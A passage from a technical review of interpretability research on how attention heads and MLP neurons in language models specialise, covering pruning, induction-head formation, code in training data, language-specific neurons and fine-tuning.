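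| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests: 64.9% to 64.3% | Accuracy on maths word problems: 86.1% to 31.7% |

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose which heads to keep using other text from the same collection, so the selection also adapted the model to that kind of text. The improvement in perplexity therefore doesn't mean that the 729 heads were harmful in general. They got a different set when they chose heads to preserve performance on another test, predicting the last word of a passage. Removing 729 random heads from GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity to about 147, so the choice of heads matters a great deal.

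Recall of memorised text depended less on which heads were removed. Removing 396 random heads from Pythia-2.8B reduced the number of passages it reproduced to 5,365, close to the 4,726 left after the selective removal. This suggests that verbatim recall depends on many heads at once.

A head can also be inactive on one type of text and active on another. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes earlier experiments on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A pruning test that used only Wikipedia text would not detect a head that is active only on code.

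One pruning result fits the conjecture. Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that the heads attending less to the start token mattered most in Gemma-3-4B. That model has 272 heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-4B. The researchers suggest that a model with fewer heads has less redundancy. If so, each head may have to do more. However, the three models also differ in training data and design.

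Adler takes the older pruning results as a sign of spare capacity and suggests that duplicate heads could also reduce noise. If four heads store the same relation and their errors are independent, averaging their outputs halves the typical error.

In the model that Sagitova and colleagues studied, heads that don't match the signal add noise under ordinary softmax. With eight heads and four hidden directions, the researchers could remove about four heads without much loss. Yet ordinary softmax also produces mixed heads in this model, so a layer can have redundant and mixed heads at the same time.

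### Whether capacity forces heads to share

If a layer must do more separate jobs than it has heads, limited capacity does force some heads to take part in more than one. But the conjecture also implies that sharing would decrease if the model had enough heads, and the evidence for this is weak. Heads mixed ten digits even when there were ten heads, and changing the softmax was enough to separate them.

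The experiments on language models with different numbers of heads measured prediction quality or differences between attention patterns, neither of which shows how many functions each head performs. Limited capacity may well have contributed to the three behaviours of head 1.4, which belongs to a small model with no MLP blocks. For larger models, the evidence supports the weaker claim that capacity is one influence on how functions are divided among heads, along with the data, the softmax and the course of training.

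## How training and its data divide work among heads

All the heads in a layer have the same design and start with random weights. Even induction heads are ordinary heads that learn their role during standard training (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). If two heads in a layer started with identical weights, training would change both in the same way and they would stay identical. Random starting weights make each head slightly more useful for some predictions than for others, and training can then amplify these differences.

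The training data determines which predictions the model has to improve, so it should influence what the heads do. But a head that matters more on code than on other text need not have formed because the training data contained code. A head that closes brackets, for example, might matter most on code yet form just as readily in a model trained only on prose with parentheses. Researchers can test whether a head matters more on code by studying one trained model, but to find out whether code caused the head to form, they have to train models on different data and compare them.

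### How much a head's weights matter

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed 16 heads through training in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. They measured how much the model's loss (its average prediction error) depends on the exact values of each head's weights.

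Their measure builds on the local learning coefficient, which applies to a whole model. Suppose training has reached the weights $w^*$, and let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the loss at $w^*$. The coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance $t$ is halved:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

In a model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the settings with a loss below $t$ lie between $-\sqrt{t}$ and $\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides this range by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda$ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on the weight, $\lambda$ is 0. A low value means many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The researchers interpret the coefficient as a measure of complexity, because it gives the number of extra bits needed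 to specify weights that halve the remaining error.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights, so the researchers sample nearby settings. They take repeated gradient steps, add random noise to each and pull the weights back towards $w^*$. This produces settings with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling avoids high losses and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

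$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big)$$

The refined version adds two restrictions. To study one head, the researchers freeze all the other weights, $u^*$, and sample only the head's own weights, $v$. To study one kind of data, they replace the loss on general text with the loss on that data, $L_{q}$. With both restrictions, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda(v^*;q)=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_{q}(u^*,v)]-L_{q}(u^*,v^*)\big)$$

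The absolute values are unreliable. Without the pull, the estimate for the loss $w^2$ would be exactly 1/2. With the researchers' settings, $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, it would be only 0.12, and a steeper loss would raise it. The method also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. Wang and colleagues rely mainly on the order of the heads' scores and on how the scores change.

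### How the heads came to differ

The heads' scores on general text followed similar curves at first, then gradually separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the roles they had identified by ablating heads and inspecting the affected text. They chose the number of groups by eye, and each layer had only eight curves, but groups fitted to this model mostly carried over to three more training runs.

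Two heads in the later layer became induction heads. Most of the others became multigram heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent ... from". In the later layer, heads that had memorised more of these sequences tended to have higher scores than heads with a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets. This fits the interpretation of the score as a measure of complexity.

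The model learned in stages. It first predicted tokens from the current token alone and then learned multigrams. Previous-token heads developed next, followed by induction heads. Some heads changed roles along the way:

- The two heads that became previous-token heads, 0.1 and 0.4, had earlier helped predict common sequences.
- At step 8,500 of 50,000, head 0.0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, head 1.0 had taken this over, and head 0.0 predicted "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago".
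- Head 0.7 first helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and later helped close brackets.

Head 0.7's later role depends partly on another layer. Head 1.5 specialises in closing brackets, and path patching showed that late in training it came to rely on multigram heads in the earlier layer for nested brackets but hardly at all for unnested ones. The researchers suggest that the earlier heads stopped handling some simple sequences as they began to support later heads. A head's role can therefore change because other heads change, even when the mix of training data stays the same.

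### When a role appears and where

Researchers can study how larger models develop in the same way when the models' developers publish checkpoints from training. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used checkpoints of Pythia models to study words with several meanings. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", for example, the first word determines which sense of "lamb" is meant. They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the noun in two sentences, and how well this distance predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

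Performance improved sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000, after about 2 billion and 4 billion tokens. In Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, two heads in the third layer began attending from the noun to the word before it at about the same time. The researchers then inserted words between that word and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3.1 (counting from one) still attended to "friendly", but head 3.2 attended mostly to "of". Head 3.2 therefore behaves largely like a previous-token head, which helps with this task because the informative word usually comes just before the noun.

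To test whether the model used the heads, Rivière and Trott set their query and key weights to zero at each checkpoint. Zeroing these weights did more harm early in training for head 3.1 and later for head 3.2. They call this shift "passing the baton", and it resembles the way "ago" moved from one head to another in the smaller model.

They also examined nine more training runs of Pythia-14M with different random seeds. The attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run. The head that attended most strongly to the informative word was in the third layer in about half of the runs and in the fourth layer in the rest. The timing of this role was much more predictable than its location.

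The study gives the timing of only one role, so it can't establish the order in which all of them develop. Induction heads emerge in the same part of training; *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) focuses on steps 1,400 to 1,500 in one of its Pythia experiments. The order is clearest in the two-layer model, where previous-token heads develop before the induction heads that depend on them.

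Step numbers from different models are also hard to compare. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form is approximately

$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in each update and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the number of sequences raises the number of tokens by about 55% but lowers the number of updates by 23%. The correlation between predictions and observations was 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference.

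### Two induction heads separated by code

The two induction heads in Wang and colleagues' model had almost the same score on general text at the end of training. The researchers then restricted the data to code from GitHub. They expected the induction heads to score higher, because code repeats syntax and variable names. They also expected the multigram heads to score lower, because many of the sequences those heads had learned are rare in code.

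The scores changed as predicted. On code, changing the weights of the induction heads raised the loss considerably more than changing those of the multigram heads in the same layer. The scores of the two induction heads also diverged, with head 1.6 scoring clearly higher than head 1.7.

Ablating each induction head in turn supported this difference. The predictions that worsened most without head 1.6 more often involved punctuation, special characters and other structural patterns than those that worsened most without head 1.7. Head 1.7 also formed several thousand training steps earlier.

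Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have significantly influenced head 1.6. They found that the head responds to code, but they didn't train a version of the model without code. Two of their four runs produced only one induction head, although all four used the same training setup. The mix of data therefore doesn't guarantee that induction will be divided between a head that favours code and one that doesn't.

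### Different heads for code, arithmetic and other languages

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, looked for similar preferences in Llama 2-7B by comparing how important each head was on general web text, code, addition and subtraction, and text in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish.

Their importance score depends on how much a head contributes to the residual stream. If the vector after the attention layer is $y$, and $z$ is one of the vectors that were added together to produce it, the score starts from

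$$p(z)=\max\big(0,\;\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. They then divide $p(z)$ by the total for all the vectors. For example, if (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), their values of $p$ are 3 and 1, so they get 75% and 25% of the importance.

Some heads that contributed little on general text were highly important in one domain. The most important heads for addition, for instance, were among the lowest-scoring heads on web text. Different heads were important for code, addition and non-English text. Addition and subtraction mostly shared heads, though several were active in only one.

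The heads' outputs are consistent with this. The researchers split the OV matrices of some of these heads into separate directions and looked at which tokens each direction promoted. One code head in layer 19 promoted forms of "return" and "function", and another in layer 17 promoted words related to Apple software, Java and Android. Heads that were active on non-English text promoted tokens from several languages.

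This evidence is correlational, because Ferrando and Voita did not remove the heads to see whether performance dropped. Their score also gives zero to a vector that points against the sum, so it could miss a head that works by suppressing a prediction. They scored each MLP block as a whole, so their results don't show how individual MLP neurons respond to code.

A study of Llama 2 found no heads dedicated to a single language, only heads for non-English text in general. It suggests that the model's training data contained too little text in each non-English language for dedicated heads to form. Testing this explanation would require a comparable model trained on more text in those languages.

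### English and Hindi heads

In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) did report heads for single languages in a more multilingual model, Cohere's Aya-23-8B, which covers 23 languages. Naufil set the output of one head at a time to zero and tested the model on the same 500 reading-comprehension questions in English and Hindi. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

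Naufil sorted the heads into four groups by whether removing each head raised or lowered accuracy in English only (English-specific), Hindi only (Hindi-specific), both languages (language-neutral) or neither (miscellaneous). Naufil lists 31 English-specific heads and 12 miscellaneous ones.

Because the study asks the same questions in both languages, different subject matter can't explain a difference between them. But the study gives no minimum size for a change and no significance test, so some heads may appear language-specific by chance. For example, if removing a head altered the result on eight questions in each language, and each was equally likely to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the gains and losses in a given language would cancel exactly 27% of the time. The head would then change accuracy in exactly one language about 40% of the time, and appear language-specific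 even though removing it was equally disruptive in both.

Other parts of the design make the groups harder to interpret:

- Naufil set heads to zero one at a time, so the loss of their average output and compensation by other heads could both distort the results.
- Naufil tested only the last 12 layers, in order to finish the project sooner, and used a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight.
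- A head specific to Hindi in this test could also serve other languages that Naufil didn't test.

Repeating the test on new questions would show whether the same heads fall into the same groups. The study is weak evidence that Aya-23 has heads for single languages. It doesn't show why Aya-23 would have them when Llama 2 apparently does not, because the studies used different methods and languages as well as models with different training data.

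### Training the same model on different data

Researchers have tested the effect of training data most directly on induction heads. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained the same two-layer model in which code had separated the two induction heads. To find tokens closely linked to these heads, they first varied each head's weights slightly and measured how the loss on individual tokens changed together with the overall loss. The tokens they found mostly completed a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat".

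They then changed how much these tokens counted in the training loss. The text itself stayed the same. They trained four models with each weighting:

| Weight on the selected tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads |
| 1 (normal training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Induction heads form earlier and become stronger |
| 4 | Induction heads form earlier and become stronger, and there are often three |

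Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. Since the model's design was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the training signal from repeated text causes induction heads to form. That signal also affects how many form. Because the number of heads is fixed, more induction heads leave fewer heads for other work, although Wang and Murfet did not report which roles the extra induction heads replaced.

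Chen and colleagues traced the effect to particular passages in the training data of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each passage $z$, they estimated how giving it more weight in training would change a head's behaviour, using the influence score

$$I(z)=-\nabla_v L(z)^{T}\,H_v^{-1}\,\nabla_v f$$

Here $v$ is the head's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the passage, $f$ measures how well the head does its job, and $H_v$ describes how the loss curves as those weights change. The most influential passages were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, program code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

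The researchers then repeated the part of training in which induction heads emerge. Skipping the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those passages made the heads form faster. Doing the same with an equal number of random passages had almost no effect. Passages chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the others, so they seem to promote the induction role rather than one particular head.

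However, no small set of passages was essential. Induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the passages during the critical period, and the altered models eventually scored about as high as the originals. By the end of the period, artificial repetitive text with patterns based on passages selected for the smallest model had also raised the score by 10% to 16% in all four models.

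Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models on 1 billion tokens of ordinary web text, varying the share of passages that contained repeated pairs of tokens. Induction heads became stronger with more repetition, and none formed at the lowest share, 30%. The amount of repetition affected how steeply the induction score rose but had no significant effect on when the rise began. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) takes a related approach, training models on natural language altered so that induction can't predict the next token.

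These experiments help explain the head that favours code. Code is repetitive, so it can encourage induction heads to form. But induction heads also formed in Aoyama and colleagues' models, which learned from English web text, so a model doesn't need a dedicated collection of code to develop them. Code could still be why one of the two induction heads came to favour punctuation and syntax. To test this, researchers could train the two-layer model several times with and without code, keeping the amount of repetition the same, and check whether a head with that preference still appears. The heads that Ferrando and Voita linked to arithmetic and non-English text, and Naufil's English and Hindi heads, would need similar comparisons.

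## How code in the training data shapes MLP neurons

Ferrando and Voita found heads in Llama 2-7B that matter more on code than on other text, but they scored each MLP block as a single unit. A block in a model of that size contains about 11,000 neurons, and circuits of neurons tend to be far more task-specific than circuits of whole components. If training on code produces specialised parts, some may be individual neurons.

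### Scoring neurons by when they are active

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to individual programming languages in two Meta models, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both models on English Wikipedia and on code in 11 languages: C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust.

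In these models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, one of which passes through a nonlinear function. The researchers count the neuron as active when the result of that function is above zero. If $p_z$ is the probability that the neuron is active on text in language $z$, its score is

$$p'_z=\frac{p_z}{\sum_{y}p_y},\qquad \text{LAPE}=-\sum_z p'_z\ln p'_z$$

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy, a measure from earlier research on human languages. A low score means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. Here are four invented neurons in a test with four languages:

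| Neuron | Python | Java | C# | English | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.72 |
| B | 5% | 60% | 60% | 5% | 0.96 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
| D | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.72 |

Neuron A looks specific to Python. Neuron B scores worse because it is active on two languages, and neuron C has the highest possible entropy. Neuron D is rarely active but gets the same score as A, because dividing by the sum removes the overall level of activity. Kargaran and colleagues therefore also required a neuron to be active in one language at least 53% of the time for CodeLlama and 55% for Llama 3.1.

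The standard method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, which gives some languages many more neurons than others. To compare languages fairly, the researchers chose the same number of neurons for each, starting with 400. They then set those neurons to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity rose in each language.

In Llama 3.1, removing a language's 400 neurons affected that language more than the others. The gap usually widened as more neurons were removed, but it stayed smaller for C#, Java, C++ and HTML.

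C# and Java may be hard to separate because the model represents them similarly. The researchers took 581 code snippets, each written in seven languages, and checked how often a snippet's vector was closer to that of its own translation than to that of any other snippet. C# matched the other languages best overall, with Java and the C family close behind. If a loop in Java and the same loop in C# produce nearly the same vector, a neuron that responds to one will usually respond to the other. HTML was not among the seven languages, so this comparison can't explain why HTML neurons were hard to isolate.

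Most of the selected neurons were in the first five layers. Those selected for only one programming language were mainly in the last three, where the model produces specific tokens and the languages differ most.

In CodeLlama, by contrast, removing a programming language's neurons changed perplexity only slightly. Removing more than 12,500 neurons, about 3.5% of the total, sometimes raised perplexity more for other languages than for the intended one. Only English had neurons whose removal clearly harmed performance on it more than on the other languages.

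### Scoring neurons by their effect on predictions

A neuron can be active on Java without helping the model to predict Java. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, therefore combined a neuron's activation with the gradient of the loss. If $a_n(s)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on code sample $s$, $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the loss and $D_L$ is a set of samples in language $L$, their programming language specialization (PLS) score is

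$$\text{PLS}(n,L)=\mathbb{E}_{s\in D_L}\Big[\,|a_n(s)|\cdot\big|\nabla_{a_n(s)}\mathcal{L}(s)\big|\,\Big]$$

For a single activation, this product is the size of the effect that attribution patching predicts for setting that activation to zero. Because the score uses absolute values, a neuron that makes predictions worse can score as highly as one that improves them.

A neuron counted as specific to a language only if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other language tested. A neuron that scored 0.9 on Java and 0.7 on C++ would fail. The researchers then kept the top 1% of the neurons by score. They tested only C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, so a neuron that would also score highly on C# could still count as specific to Java.

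Yin and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model specialised in code. They set each programming language's neurons to zero and tested the models on HumanEval-X, a code-writing benchmark with 164 problems per language. A problem counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all the tests. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the relative change in the share of problems solved in the language whose neurons they zeroed.

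| Language | Llama: number removed | Selected | Random | Qwen: number removed | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | −86% | −35% | 1,931 | −49% | −8% |
| Java | 1,008 | −44% | +4% | 1,809 | −48% | −6% |
| Python | 4,656 | −83% | −18% | 9,400 | −43% | −29% |
| Go | 315 | −88% | −5% | 6,110 | −94% | −19% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | −43% | −1% | 1,463 | −19% | −4% |

Removing the selected neurons always had a larger effect than removing random ones, although the difference was fairly small for Python in Qwen. The clearest case is Go in Llama, where removing 315 neurons reduced the number of Go problems solved from 57 to 7 but the number of Python problems only from 76 to 73.

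Removing one language's neurons often reduced performance on other languages too. Removing the C++ neurons cut performance on Java by 36% in Llama and 24% in Qwen, but removing the Java neurons cut performance on C++ by only 9% and 6%. In Qwen the two sets were about the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. Removing the Python neurons cut performance on JavaScript by 78% in Llama but by only 1% in Qwen. Yin and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' design or training data are responsible, but they did not test this.

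They also found neurons with high scores in every language. Removing these neurons, which made up less than 1% of each model's total, left both models unable to solve any problem. But removing the same number of random neurons also reduced performance by 49% to 77%, depending on the model and language, so setting this many activations to zero is very disruptive in itself.

These results don't isolate MLP neurons, because the researchers also removed units in the attention layers. Their percentages imply about 1.4 million units in Llama-3.1-8B, roughly three times its number of MLP neurons. The number of neurons per language also doesn't reliably measure how much of the model that language uses. The researchers found over 14 times as many neurons for Python as for Go in Llama, which they attribute to Python producing stronger activations.

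Yin and colleagues also tried LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B, where it failed their test. Removing the neurons it selected for Java slightly improved performance on Java, and removing those it selected for Python harmed JavaScript far more than Python. Kargaran and colleagues had found more selective effects with LAPE in the same model, but they chose different numbers of neurons and measured perplexity. Perplexity averages over all tokens, whereas one wrong token can make a program fail. Whether a model appears to have language-specific neurons therefore depends on both the score used to select neurons and the test used to measure the effect of removing them.

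### CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 as a natural experiment

Kargaran and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because its later training focused on code. According to *Code Llama* (2023), the 7B model started from the weights of Llama 2 and then trained on 500 billion tokens from a code-heavy dataset. Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens of general text and code. The two models could serve as a partial natural experiment on the effect of code, but they also differ in several other ways:

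- Llama 3.1 saw far more data in total.
- CodeLlama learned mostly from general text first and from code later.
- Llama 3.1 has a larger vocabulary, so it splits the same code into different tokens.
- Llama 3.1 has about 14,300 neurons per layer, compared with about 11,000 in CodeLlama.

CodeLlama may not have been trained on more code than Llama 3.1. If only a tenth of Llama 3.1's training data was code, that would be 1.5 trillion tokens, three times all the tokens in CodeLlama's code-heavy stage. The comparison is therefore more about the share and timing of code than the amount.

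Some of the evidence also fits the suggestion poorly. If CodeLlama used the same neurons for several languages because it represented them alike, its vectors for a snippet and its translation should match more closely than Llama 3.1's do. Kargaran and colleagues found the reverse for every pair of languages. Qwen2.5-Coder is also specialised in code, yet removing its Go neurons mainly harmed its performance on Go. The Qwen2.5-Coder result doesn't rule the suggestion out, because it came from the PLS score, which neither study applied to CodeLlama.

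Comparing CodeLlama with Llama 2 7B would be more informative, because CodeLlama was trained starting from Llama 2 and has nearly the same design. A third model, made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text, would show whether any difference came from code or just from more training.

### Lists of neurons change during training

Even a well-controlled comparison would need to account for neurons changing roles. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) argues that neuron studies, including those by Kargaran and Yin and their colleagues, lack much of what a measurement needs. These studies should state the population of text the result applies to, the unit of measurement, and how much the result would change with a new sample of text.

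Wilam's method measures how strongly a neuron responds to a construct, such as a Python `for` loop. It takes the neuron's average activation on the word `for` when it begins a loop and subtracts the average when `for` has another role, such as inside a comment. It expresses the activations in units of the neuron's normal variation on ordinary code. Wilam repeats the measurement with a second set of prompts to estimate the noise.

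*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) used the same method to track 169 Python constructs through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. It defined a construct's carriers as the 5% of neurons that responded most to it. At any one checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two sets of prompts overlapped by about 84%.

For 16 constructs, Wilam could also measure the loss at positions where grammar largely determines the next token. This loss mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the carriers of all 169 constructs kept changing until the end. Late in training, over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the share of carriers that dropped out was 30 percentage points above the noise.

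Removing the current carriers at the end of training raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing random neurons, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about a third. Removing the carriers from the 4% mark raised it by only 0.14 more, which Wilam could not distinguish from no difference. The replacement was not random, since 57% of the neurons that dropped out of a set later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set.

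A list of Java neurons may therefore describe only the checkpoint it was made from. Wilam studied one model and much larger sets of neurons than the language studies did, so the rate of change may not be the same for the neurons in those studies. But *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found a similar pattern in two models whose MLP blocks consist of several smaller networks, called experts. The correlation between neurons' importance rankings at the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34 in one model and 0.45 in the other. Neurons changed in importance even when the model kept sending tokens to the same experts.

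In the OpenCoder results, neurons mostly became less shared between constructs during training. The overlap between carriers fell by more than the noise for 80% of the pairs of constructs and rose for only 13%. These pairs were within one language, so different languages could still come to share more neurons. How often a construct appeared in code had almost no relation to how quickly its carriers changed.

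### Changing the share of code

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained 374-million-parameter models on different mixtures of English web text and GitHub code, using five random seeds for each mixture.

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from 0% to 90%. More code meant less English, which could itself lower performance. In the other set, they kept the amount of English at 132 billion tokens and added increasing amounts of code, up to half the data. They also trained models on English alone, with the same total number of tokens as these mixtures, to separate the effect of code from that of extra data.

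Training on code helped most when the output had a formal structure. In one task, the model turned sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into expressions that label roles, with the hedgehog as the agent. On the harder examples, which used familiar phrases in new positions, the fitted trend implied a gain of about 15 percentage points as the training data went from no code to all code. The gain seems to come from matching words to the right roles, since the models did not become better at balancing brackets.

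Arithmetic also improved. When the total amount of training data was fixed, accuracy peaked with code at 40% to 50% of the data. Models got worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of word parts, interpreting indirect answers and recalling general knowledge. On the passive-voice task, models trained on English plus added code did worse than models trained on the same total amount of data in English alone, even though both had seen at least 132 billion tokens of English.

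Petty and colleagues show that code changes what small models can do, but they did not examine the models' neurons. Later experiments suggest where such effects might lie. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract data generated by simple procedures, then copied only some of the weights into new models. Copying the attention layers helped most on Java code, copying the MLP blocks helped most on ordinary English, and copying both worked better on documented code and informal mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that the benefits of this kind of pretraining transferred most consistently through the attention layers.

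The early training data in these experiments was not real code, so the experiments don't show where a model stores what it learns from GitHub. But they are a reason not to assume that the benefits of code lie mainly in MLP neurons. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, also traced a benefit of artificial data to attention. Heads that formed during training on formal languages remained important for English syntax after the model was trained on English.

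### Does further training add parts or strengthen old ones?

Training on code also seems to help with entity tracking, which means following facts about things in a text, such as which box holds the apple. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) compared ordinary models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B did better whenever the contents of the boxes changed, but the gains for the 7B model were small.

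Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how such a gain arises. They compared the original Llama-7B with versions fine-tuned (trained further) on arithmetic instead of code. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, and the model had to name what was in one of them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 66% to 82%.

The original model has a circuit of 72 heads that locates the right object by its position in the list and then copies it. The researchers kept these heads active in the fine-tuned models and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages. The resulting circuits reached 72% and 73% accuracy, more than the entire original model. Matching the fine-tuned models' full 82% required more heads. The circuits found directly in those models had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72, and the added heads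 did the same kinds of work.

The researchers also copied activations from a fine-tuned model into the original while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was alone enough to raise the original model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing method and brought more heads into it. But the copied outputs also reflect any changes in earlier layers, including the MLP blocks. The researchers left all the MLP blocks in the circuit, so the experiment can't show whether individual neurons changed.

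Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly and reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and two larger models on the tasks themselves, then compared circuits at successive checkpoints. The heads and MLP blocks in the circuits stayed mostly the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much, mostly in the middle layers.

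The two findings are compatible. Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well, so fine-tuning could improve a method that already worked. Models that start with low accuracy may need to connect their components differently. Even when a circuit keeps the same MLP block, many of the block's neurons can change.

Yin and colleagues tested whether it helps to focus training on the language-specific neurons they had identified. When they updated only the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that contained Python neurons, the model solved 46% of Python problems, up from 36%. It solved 42% with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices. Training this way on one language lowered performance on the other languages by 2.6%, averaged over all five target languages, compared with 7.0% for LoRA. The scores are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests only about 50 problems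 per language, so the Python advantage over LoRA may amount to two problems. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training on Python changes the same neurons.

### From data to neurons to tasks

Researchers have tested some links between code in the training data and a model's abilities by changing the data or the model, but they have only inferred others.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| More code changes performance on other tasks | Shown by controlled training of small models |
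| Repetitive passages, including code, speed up the formation of induction heads | Shown by retraining small models |
| Certain units matter more for writing one programming language | Shown by ablation in two models, with attention units included |
| Code-heavy training makes languages share neurons | Inferred from two models that differ in many ways |
| Neurons shaped by code produce the gains on structured output and arithmetic | Inferred, with no direct test |

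Chen and colleagues designed the influence scores behind the second link to apply to neurons too, but their retraining experiments covered only heads. One way to test the fourth link would be to apply the scores to the neurons that Yin and colleagues selected.

Testing the last link would require examining neurons in models like those of Petty and colleagues. Researchers could score the neurons at several checkpoints and random seeds to separate the effect of code from the normal turnover Wilam found. They could then remove the neurons that become more important as the share of code rises. If these neurons are responsible for the gains, removing them should eliminate the advantage on structured output and leave performance on other tasks mostly unchanged.

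## What happens to heads as models grow

Most of the heads described so far belong to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger models have more heads, but they usually also have more layers, wider heads and more training data. Each of these differences could change how heads specialise or are shared across tasks.

### What grows with a model

One can infer little about a model's heads from its parameter count. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, but their designs differ in several ways at once. The layer counts, head counts and head sizes in the table are from Yin and Steinhardt.

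| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Dimensions per head | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 | 512 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 | 2,560 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 4,096 |

Pythia-1B has only a third as many heads as Pythia-410M, but each is four times as wide. In the GPT-2 family, every head has 64 dimensions, and the number of heads rises from 144 in GPT-2 Small to 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Researchers can vary the number of heads at a fixed width, as Kerce and Fox did, but those comparing published models are limited to the combinations of number and width that the developers chose. Training data matters separately, since Catteau and colleagues found that specialised heads can appear when only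 the dataset grows.

There are two competing predictions about larger models. With more heads available, each head could specialise more finely. Or the model could learn so many more jobs that each head has to do more of them. If a model does $J$ jobs, each job involves $m$ heads on average and there are $H$ heads, then

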